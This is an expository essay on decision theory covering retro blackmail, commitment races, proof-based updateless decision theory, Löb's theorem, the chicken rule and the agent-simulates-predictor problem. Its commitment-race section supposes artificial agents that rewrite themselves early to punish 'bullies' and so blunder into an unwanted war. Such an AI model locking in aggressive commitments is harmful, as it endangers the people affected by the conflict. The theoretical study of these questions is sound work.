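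A CDT agent doesn't modify itself to refuse to pay, even if it selects whole policies. It regards the agent in the researcher's prediction as a separate agent whose decisions it can't affect. If the predicted agent modifies itself to refuse, the researcher won't release the virus, and the real agent gains nothing by doing the same. If the predicted agent doesn't modify itself, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and the real agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million if it has bound itself to refuse. The modification therefore never seems to help and might cost $50 million, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays.

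The CDT agent would even pay to avoid the modification. If it believes with probability q that the agent in the prediction will decline, it expects the modification to cost q × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that when q is 1, the agent would pay $49 million to keep its code unchanged. It would then lose another $100 million to the researcher, for a total of $149 million.

A UDT agent treats its decision and the predicted one as outputs of the same algorithm. If the algorithm's output is to refuse, then both the predicted decision and the actual one are refusals, and the researcher leaves the agent alone.

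| Agent | Ordinary blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays $100 million | Pays $100 million |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses and loses nothing | Pays $100 million |
| UDT | Refuses and loses nothing | Refuses and loses nothing |

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor. Suppose the researcher is wrong with probability e whatever the agent's policy. An agent that refuses faces the virus with probability e and loses an average of e × $150 million. An agent that pays faces it with probability 1 − e and loses an average of (1 − e) × $100 million. Refusing is cheaper on average if e is below 0.4. If the researcher is wrong one time in a hundred, refusing costs $1.5 million on average and paying costs $99 million.

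It is less clear how much retro blackmail matters to people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from 2023 or later, points out that hardly anyone has predicted humans closely enough to tell in advance whether they would adopt a theory like UDT. A person who resolves today to follow such a theory is therefore unlikely to suffer for not having done so earlier. The problem is more serious for a program, because someone might keep its original code for years.

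### Good policies and rational acts

Many philosophers accept that an agent may benefit from being disposed to refuse blackmail, but deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the threat has been made. Derek Parfit described a man who threatens to kill a family unless the father opens a safe. The father takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit held that it is rational for the father to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally.

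Wolfgang Schwarz applies this distinction to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar situation again. According to the theory, the person should not pay, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the person already faces the threat, and no choice can now prevent it. He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

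Whether a UDT agent would refuse depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and the blackmailer is wrong with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. A UDT agent would pay the dollar to a very good predictor that is wrong more often than that. Schwarz's objection still applies to more reliable blackmailers, because a UDT agent threatened by one accepts ruin to save $1.

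MacAskill (2019) argues in *A critique of functional decision theory* that the theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that an agent should take the best option when it is certain what each one will give it. In MacAskill's best-known example, a person chooses between two boxes, one of which visibly contains a bomb.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a slightly simplified version of the problem. The last person in the universe must take either the left box or the right box. Taking the right box will cover the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box is empty if Omega predicted that the person would take it even on seeing a bomb inside. Otherwise it holds a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it. Omega is long dead and made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. The person looks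 in the left box and sees a bomb.

A policy of taking the left box carries one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. A policy of taking the right box when there is a bomb on the left makes hours of cleaning almost certain. Someone who thinks burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning therefore prefers the first policy. If they follow UDT, they take the left box even when they can see the bomb in it.

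Defenders of CDT think this is plainly the wrong choice. Their opponents reply that a person who follows this policy will almost never see the bomb. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether to judge the act by the one case the person is in or by all the cases the policy covers.

Schwarz argues that comparing how well agents do can't settle the matter, because the result depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received a blackmail demand, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who builds an agent should count the effects of its dispositions on what others do. But he notes that the engineer should avoid functional decision theory if somebody has set out to punish agents that use it. Supporters of the theory regard such cases as unfair,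 since someone could just as easily punish agents that use CDT.

In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent must decide whether to have children. It knows that children would make its life miserable, and it believes that its father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the agent would probably not exist. By this reasoning, an agent that prefers a miserable life to not existing should have children. An ordinary commitment could not have had this effect, because the agent didn't exist to make one before its father decided. Acting on a policy that would have been good to adopt earlier can therefore leave an agent much worse off, even if it had no earlier chance to adopt one.

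An engineer can also make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. Schwarz suggests building a CDT agent with a vengeful streak. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, refusing costs the agent $50 million more than paying, so an agent that values its pride at more than $50 million will refuse. The researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus. If the pride was part of the original code, it also prevents retro blackmail.

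The same method works for a player that foresees its opponent's number in the demand game. A demand of $6 leaves this player $4, and higher demands leave it less. If it values refusing an unfair demand at slightly more than $4, it will turn down every demand above $5, and an opponent who knows this will write 5. A vengeful CDT agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

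Other philosophers have tried to defend the act itself. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan even when the plan conflicts with its current preferences. Some philosophers argue that it is rational not to reconsider the plan. Others argue that it is rational to act as the most beneficial way of deliberating recommends. UDT resembles the second approach. Someone who accepts Parfit's distinction can grant that a procedure is beneficial and still deny that every act it recommends is rational.

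*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a compromise. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. The post invites readers to make a single, permanent "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. This is meant to produce the same choices as functional decision theory without any claim that those choices are rational. A person who has made the great commitment and sees the bomb takes the left box out of loyalty to their past self, knowing that the other box would be better for them.

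The proposal's advantage is that a CDT agent can accept most of it, since CDT already recommends making useful commitments before they are needed. It is less successful as a complete substitute for UDT, because people who resolve to burn to death may not be able to go through with it. The post calls this an empirical question. One LessWrong commenter also thought it premature to give up the word "rational" before ruling out a better account of what it means.

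The post's author doesn't fully accept the truce either. The post is part of a series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which argues that the full version of these theories depends on metaphysical claims and that those claims are true.

### Commitment races

If being predicted lets a player lead, both players may want to be the one whose policy the other takes as given. Suppose each player in the demand game can either commit to demanding $9 before learning anything about the other, or wait to see what the other has done and then give its best reply. Suppose also that they split the money evenly if both wait.

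| | Other player waits | Other player commits early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| Commit early | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each player does best to commit if the other waits, and to wait if the other commits. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each commits early with probability 0.8. Both commit and get nothing 64 percent of the time, and each averages $1.80. If the early demand is $6 instead of $9, each commits with probability 0.2 and averages $4.80.

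*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gave such contests their name. Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster. He describes these agents as bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and will themselves give in to any credible threat. They don't care whether someone else's earlier bad behavior produced the options they face.

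Kokotajlo's post explains that going first in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. An agent that works out its opponent's policy before settling its own will tend to adapt to it, even if the opponent doesn't act until years later. This gives an agent a reason to settle its policy while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so he expects agents to have strong incentives to do it early.

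In one of his examples, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. They define bullying slightly differently, because each uses a different formula for a fair division. Many years later they meet, and each regards the other's demands as bullying. Their commitments lead them into a war that neither wanted. Either could have avoided it by learning more before committing, but an agent that waits risks meeting one that has already committed.

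Yudkowsky disagreed in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, arguing that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears to have committed. In his view, a sensible agent refuses an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, so an opponent gains nothing by making the demand earlier. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents must defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he thinks we should similarly doubt that whoever commits first gets $9.

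Kokotajlo replied that agents who respond this way are not the kind he had in mind, because they don't simply choose the act with the best consequences. He hopes advanced artificial agents will respond this way, but isn't confident that they will. Another commenter pointed out that an aggressive opponent may reason just as Yudkowsky's agent does. If it expects to lose bargaining power by compromising, it may adopt its own rule of never giving way. Refusing its demands then doesn't change its behavior, and both sides lose.

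Wei Dai was also less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's rule for one game into a general decision theory. Dai thought the best anyone can do might be to try to win the races as cleverly as they can, perhaps while cooperating where possible. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

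Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't remove the problem because it forces an agent to choose between two benefits. Using what it learns helps the agent act well in a complicated world, while ignoring it prevents others from influencing the agent through that information. The agent can't get both benefits by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, an opponent can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a policy it chose without knowing them.

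Yudkowsky objected to this picture too, arguing that an updateless agent need not fear information because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. This is a good answer if the past self had a sensible prior and had worked out what the prior implies. Soto is concerned with agents that must choose a policy before they have worked out what their priors imply, and whose priors may differ from their opponents'. Soto sees no convincing reason to expect these agents to choose compatible policies, and thinks it less than 50% likely that superintelligent agents would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

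It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. Soto likens an agent that commits to aggression to a gambler who stakes everything on a favorable bet. Such an agent wins a lot if its opponents are timid and suffers badly if they aren't. An agent that updates can always avoid a collision by giving its best reply, so it may last longer, but it may also lose most of its resources to opponents who exploit this.

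Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could reduce the danger by controlling the order in which it learns things. It could study bargaining in general and put off thinking about what any particular opponent might have committed to until it has found a policy with good properties. That would give it time to think without immediately giving up the chance to lead. But it would need to know in advance which lines of thought to avoid, and Soto warns that even basic reasoning about an opponent's incentives can reveal what the opponent is likely to do.

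## UDT as a search for proofs

The formula for UDT 1.1 does not specify how M, the "mathematical intuition", should treat the supposition that a program returns something other than its actual output. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions "counterpossibles". Without a rule for evaluating them, nobody can prove whether a UDT agent takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

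Several LessWrong users therefore replaced M with a search for formal proofs. The agent looks for proofs that its policies lead to certain outcomes and picks the policy with the best outcome it can prove. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. Its environment is also a program, so a proof of what that program does must account for every copy of the agent inside it, including copies written in disguised code.

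### Arithmetic, soundness and oracles

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements about programs, such as "program A outputs 5". If a program stops and gives an output, PA can prove that it does, because a proof can follow the run step by step.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

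A provability oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given statement has a proof. An ordinary program can list all possible proofs one by one. It will eventually find a proof of the statement if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best policy, not to write a practical program.

Most of the trouble with this approach comes from the logical rule that a false statement implies everything, because "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the example that for an agent in a deterministic universe, it is true that if the agent had taken any other action, Santa would have appeared.

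### The algorithm

Let A() be the policy that the agent's program returns and E() the outcome that the environment's program computes. Soares and Fallenstein's agent works as follows:

1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and puts its policies in a fixed order.
2. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through the policies and asks the oracle whether PA proves "A() = this policy implies E() = this outcome".
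3. It returns the first policy for which the answer is yes.
4. If the answer is no for every policy, it moves on to the next outcome.
5. If it reaches the end of the list without finding a proof, it returns the first policy.

The A() in these statements is the program that runs these steps. It can refer to itself without circularity by quining, a standard technique for writing a program that contains a description of its own code.

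In Newcomb's problem, the environment runs A() twice, as Dai's world-program does. The outcomes, from best to worst, are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. PA can prove from the environment's code alone that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and that taking both leads to $1,000.

The agent first checks whether PA proves that either action leads to $1,001,000. Suppose PA proved this for taking one box. PA also proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and it can't lead to both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. But the agent takes one box as soon as the oracle confirms the proof for $1,001,000, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, and the same argument applies to taking both boxes. The agent therefore moves on to $1,000,000, finds the proof for one-boxing, and takes one box.

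The algorithm also gives the expected results in the demand game. Suppose the opponent runs A(), makes its best reply, and answers a 10 with a 5, so that a 10 earns nothing. PA proves that writing any number n from 0 to 9 earns n dollars, so the agent writes 9. If the opponent instead writes 9 without examining the agent, PA proves that writing 1 earns $1 and that every other number earns nothing, so the agent writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein use their story of the human who demands $9 to illustrate a flaw in this algorithm.

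The environment's program can represent chance by computing an average. In counterfactual mugging, E() would average the results for heads and tails. PA then proves that the policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Searching for the best outcome first matters because an agent that searches differently can fail at a much simpler problem. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "A() = 5 implies E() = x, and A() = 10 implies E() = y", where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

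The agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. One would not expect it to find such a proof, since the environment pays whatever the agent takes.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Let □P mean "P is provable in PA". Löb's theorem is then

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. This is surprising because the implication looks harmless for any P, so one might expect PA to prove it for every statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the formula first appeared in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that didn't discuss arithmetic.

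The proof of the theorem uses a statement L that refers to its own provability. L is constructed so that PA proves it equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P". It can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, so is the equivalent statement "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
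3. If P is provable, then P is true, by assumption. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. PA can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it can prove P.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let P be "A() = 5 implies E() = 5, and A() = 10 implies E() = 0". Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P or of another statement in which x is greater than y, and takes the $5. The environment then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A() = 10 is false and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

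The statement that taking the $10 leads to nothing is a spurious counterfactual. PA can prove it only because PA can also prove that the agent won't take the $10. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. The agent makes no logical error, since everything it has proved is true. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because the agent's choice of the $5 makes the statement true.

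A person who knows they will take the $10 may conclude that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making therefore does something that nobody has yet written down, even for a choice where everything about the world is known. They study the problem for this reason, and not because they expect intelligent machines to pick the smaller bill.

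### How a spurious proof comes first

In this example, the agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the same failure also occurs when the agent treats its options alike. That agent finds one provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher one.

Suppose this agent checks the payoffs for the $5 bill starting with 5, and for the $10 bill starting with 0. If it is provable that the agent takes the $5, it is also provable that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent finds this before the correct payoff of 10, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, it does. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $5, and so the agent takes it.

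The derivation works only if the agent knows the order of its search, because it has to infer "I will find that proof first" from "a proof exists". Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps can't always be valid, because the agent could then use the same steps to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Looking for short proofs first helps in the simplest version of the problem, where the correct proof is very short. But Slepnev's 2012 post shows that this can easily fail. Suppose the environment performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A proof that the 10 is available has to include the steps of that calculation. A spurious proof may be much shorter, because it is about an action the agent won't take and can leave the calculation out. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

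Slepnev also describes an agent that takes advice from a separate program, checking the program's proofs and acting on them only if they are valid. A malicious adviser can still get the agent to accept 5 instead of 10 by giving it a valid, self-fulfilling proof. So even an agent that checks every step of its reasoning needs to be careful about where its proofs come from.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in 2011, which Slepnev published that December. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. This is the chicken rule, which LessWrong users also call "playing chicken with the universe". The rule is unrelated to the payoffs in the game of Chicken.

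Slepnev's agent has a provability oracle and follows three steps:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a implies E() = u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that PA proves "one box implies $1,000,000" and "both boxes implies $1,000". This follows from the environment's code, whatever the agent's program is.

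The second lemma is that PA doesn't prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that taking one box leads to $42. Since it also proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box in step 1, so PA would have proved something false. The same goes for taking both boxes. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the correct payoffs in step 2, and takes one box in step 3.

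Slepnev originally concluded in the post that such a proof would make the formal system inconsistent, but corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" and the agent then does a, PA has proved a falsehood, but it contradicts itself only if it also proves "A() = a". A later exchange in the comments showed that it would prove both for the action the agent checks first. PA can prove that a proof of "A() ≠ a" would make the agent do a. If PA had such a proof, it could therefore also prove "A() = a". For actions checked later, PA would also have to prove that the rule hadn't already applied to an earlier one, so consistency alone doesn't rule out such a proof.

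PA can't prove the second lemma, because the lemma depends on PA being sound. The agent doesn't need to prove the lemma, though, as long as PA is in fact sound.

### What the rule guarantees

Slepnev showed that the agent returns whichever action its formal system proves to be best, if there is one. This makes precise what it means for a deterministic agent to choose well. An earlier version limited the length of the proofs the agent could use, and Slepnev disliked that the limit was an arbitrary constant.

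But if PA can't prove what some action leads to, the agent gives up in step 2. Slepnev said this often happens in games between players who aren't identical. The proof for Newcomb's problem carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, where PA can prove that both players do the same thing. In the comments, Slepnev called games with different programs moderately difficult and said he didn't know how to start on games with different payoffs.

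Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma follow the chicken rule and run the same program, except that one checks "defect" first and the other checks "cooperate" first. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that it proves everything. If it did, the rule would apply to both players, and one would defect while the other cooperated. PA therefore can't prove that they always act alike, and at least one of them gives up.

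### Does the agent have to blind itself?

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code.

PA can't prove which action the agent won't take, but the agent's ignorance is fairly limited, since anyone who assumes that PA is sound can work out that the agent takes one box, as in the two lemmas. Slepnev describes determinism in this model as just beyond the formal system's reach.

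Benson-Tilsen also proves that an agent of this general design needs something like the chicken rule. Given only the lists of actions and possible payoffs, the agent is guaranteed the best available result only if it checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. This search order works like the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff, and the agent would then take such an action. Benson-Tilsen regards this result as only weak evidence that agents with unlimited powers of deduction must limit their self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also gives a method for predicting what agents with other search orders do.

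Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has no separate chicken rule because it already checks the best outcomes first. In the 5-and-10 problem, it first looks for a proof that some action leads to 10. If it checks the $10 bill before the $5 bill, it finds a proof immediately and takes the $10. Because this search is short, PA can prove in advance that the agent takes the $10. PA can then also prove the spurious claim that taking the $5 leads to 10, but the agent never looks for that proof because it has already found one for the $10. So the agent can sometimes predict its own choice without making a worse choice as a result.

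Slepnev later rewrote UDT in provability logic, which makes this kind of argument easier to check. *A primer on provability logic* explains that this is ordinary propositional logic plus the symbol □ for "provable". Let a stand for "the agent takes the $10" and u for "the payoff is 10". An agent that takes the $10 if and only if it can prove that doing so pays 10 satisfies a ↔ □(a → u). The environment satisfies u ↔ a. Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is always provable, a is true, and the agent takes the $10. An ordinary program can work out what the agent does, without an oracle, in any problem that can be written this way with finitely many actions and outcomes.

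But best-first search protects an agent only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Suppose someone uses Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm to find the best policy for a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it earns 3. If the algorithm checks "Medium" before "High", it names "Medium" as the best policy. Nothing exposes the mistake, because the program outputs "Low" whatever the algorithm finds. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program like this, or a rock with "Low" written on it, is complicated enough to count as an agent.

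### Probabilities instead of proofs

Most realistic agents have to reason with probabilities, and they can't condition on an action they are certain not to take. Benson-Tilsen considers a version of the chicken rule in which the agent immediately takes any action with probability zero. In the framework Benson-Tilsen discusses, this rule may raise the action's probability only to an infinitely small value.

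The agent can also try every action occasionally, so that it has some experience of each. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this practice, called epsilon-exploration, as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. Exploration only works if the agent can't predict when it will happen. Otherwise, the agent could treat its experiments as special cases and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

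A small probability of acting differently doesn't ensure that the agent imagines the alternative sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself damaged, with all the other bad effects of that damage, so it goes left, even though the right path might be much better for an undamaged agent.

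Deliberate experiments avoid this mistake, but they can still mislead an agent that other players predict. Suppose an opponent in the demand game can foresee what a player usually writes but not its rare experiments. The player usually writes 5, so the opponent writes 5 too. Whenever the player tries a 9, both get nothing, so the player learns not to write 9. If its policy were to write 9, the opponent would foresee this and write 1. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with the opposite result, in which a security guard who steals as a rare experiment may get away with it, while one who steals habitually would never get the job.

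### When "implies" doesn't mean "would lead to"

A more recent objection is that the chicken rule covers only proofs about the action itself. An agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. Someone who studies its code might prove that it will picture a 5, and also that it would picture a 10 if it were going to take the $10. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. A perfect predictor's forecast could play the same role as the mental picture.

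This objection doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5 and that taking the $10 requires picturing a 10, then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so if PA is sound, it can't prove both facts. The objection is stronger against an agent without an oracle, which might find the contradiction and act on it before it notices what the two facts imply about its choice.

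A harder case comes from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 seems clearly better, but the agent takes action 2:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
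2. PA can check that this proof makes the agent take action 1, so it also proves that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff for action 1 is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By a famous theorem of Kurt Gödel, a system like PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that taking action 1 leads to 0. The proof doesn't rely on "the agent won't take action 1", which PA can't prove here. If it could, it would also prove that action 1 leads to 10, and the agent would take it. The chicken rule is therefore not triggered.

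This also casts doubt on attempts to recognize spurious counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that "P implies Q" is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P. Slepnev replied that one could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

The chicken rule even helps create cases like this. Suppose an agent that follows the rule takes one box. PA must leave open that it takes both, so the agent takes both in some imaginary world that obeys PA's axioms. In any such world, it does so because PA has "proved" that it won't. The agent thus judges the action it rejects by what would happen if PA proved falsehoods. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs depend only on what the agent does. But payoffs can also depend on what PA proves, for instance if the predictor forecasts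 the agent's action by searching for proofs about it.

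## When the UDT player can compute the prediction

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power costs the agent $999,000. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, rather than simulating it. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's entire program before choosing. Slepnev published the problem, known as "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*.

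The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast. It then gives that forecast a probability of 1, whichever option it considers. If box B holds X dollars, taking it alone earns X and taking both boxes earns X + 1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating the agent, so it leaves box B empty. The agent correctly learns from its simulation that box B is empty and takes both boxes, as the predictor forecast. Neither has reasoned incorrectly, but an agent that the predictor could expect to take only box B would have left with $1,000,000.

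The agent is in much the same position as the UDT player who foresees that a human will write 9. In a reply to Chris Leong's question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2019), Wei Dai describes ASP as a distillation of the demand game, which Dai believes no one had raised earlier as a difficulty for UDT. Drescher remembers ASP as coming from some Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that Dai and others had discussed.

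An agent that computes the forecast learns what is in box B, just as it would if the box were transparent. A UDT agent takes only box B even when it can see the million, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet looked. If it treated a computed forecast the same way, it would compare four policies.

| If the forecast is "one box" | If the forecast is "both boxes" | Probability of a "one box" forecast | Agent's average |
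|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | x | $1,000 + $999,000x |
| Both boxes | One box | y | $1,001,000y |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0 | $1,000 |

The rules of the problem don't determine x or y, because either forecast would be correct for an agent that does what the predictor forecasts and wrong for an agent that does the opposite. Always taking one box is at least as good as every other policy unless y is above 1000/1001, which would require a predictor that nearly always errs in the agent's favor. But UDT 1.1 never compares these policies, because it isn't updateless about facts it has computed.

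### Two cases with proofs

Slepnev made the problem precise by having both players search for proofs. The agent generates every proof up to some length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor can only generate proofs up to a much shorter length N, but it has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. It reasons as follows:

1. The agent has time to run the predictor, so for some amount X it will prove that one box earns X and that both boxes earn X + 1,000.
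2. If the agent took one box anyway, it must also have found a proof that one box earns more than X + 1,000.
3. The agent's system would then have proved two different payoffs for an action the agent really takes, so the system would be inconsistent.
4. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent takes both boxes.

One reader complained that the problem doesn't say what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. Patrick LaVictoire later settled this point in two cases where Omega fills box B only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The cases use PA and the stronger ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, but PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent. The agent searches for the best outcome first, as in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm.

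| Case | Omega searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All PA proofs | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Both results use the same lemma. Let P be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that P stops within a certain number of steps. ZFC then also has a short proof that P outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that P outputs 1. If PA proves that P outputs 1, then P does output 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if P outputs 1, PA can prove this by tracing P's run step by step. The ZFC proof is short because it only has to show that such a PA proof exists, without tracing the run itself.

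When the agent trusts the predictor, P is the agent's program. Omega fills box B exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box, so by the lemma ZFC quickly proves that Omega fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000. It first looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000. As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, it can't find one if ZFC is consistent, so it moves on to $1,000,000 and takes one box. Its run is finite, so PA can prove that the agent takes one box, and Omega finds this proof and fills the box.

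When the agent simulates the predictor, P is Omega's program, and PA can prove whether Omega fills the box. If Omega fills it, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 and takes both. If Omega leaves it empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, for taking both. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way. Omega finds a short proof of this in ZFC and leaves the box empty.

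LaVictoire's sequel, *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's and gets the same two results without limiting the length of any proof, so the results don't depend on the exact limits of the searches. ZFC keeps its role, but its user now has a provability oracle. PA gains as axioms all true statements of the form "no number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. One of these is that PA is consistent, which means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

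The agent that takes one box can prove that Omega's forecasts are true. A forecast of "one box" then implies that the agent takes one box, so the agent can treat the contents of box B as depending on its choice. It also lacks the time to run Omega's unlimited search, so it has no separate proof that the box is full or empty. The agent that takes both boxes has time to run the search but can't prove that Omega's forecasts are true, because PA can't rule out that ZFC is inconsistent and that Omega has "proved" something false about the agent. It therefore treats Omega's answer as just another finished calculation.

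### Is the agent right to take both boxes?

One reader of LaVictoire's first two cases suggested that taking both boxes could be the right choice for an agent that can't establish that the predictor's system is consistent. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that Omega is reliable. An agent limited to PA doesn't know this about a predictor that uses ZFC, so it can't infer from its own choice that the prediction matched.

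The same reader was still uneasy that PA proves taking one box leads to $0 but doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. If PA could prove that the agent takes both boxes, it would prove both statements, since a false supposition implies anything. An agent that regarded the prediction as open would prove neither.

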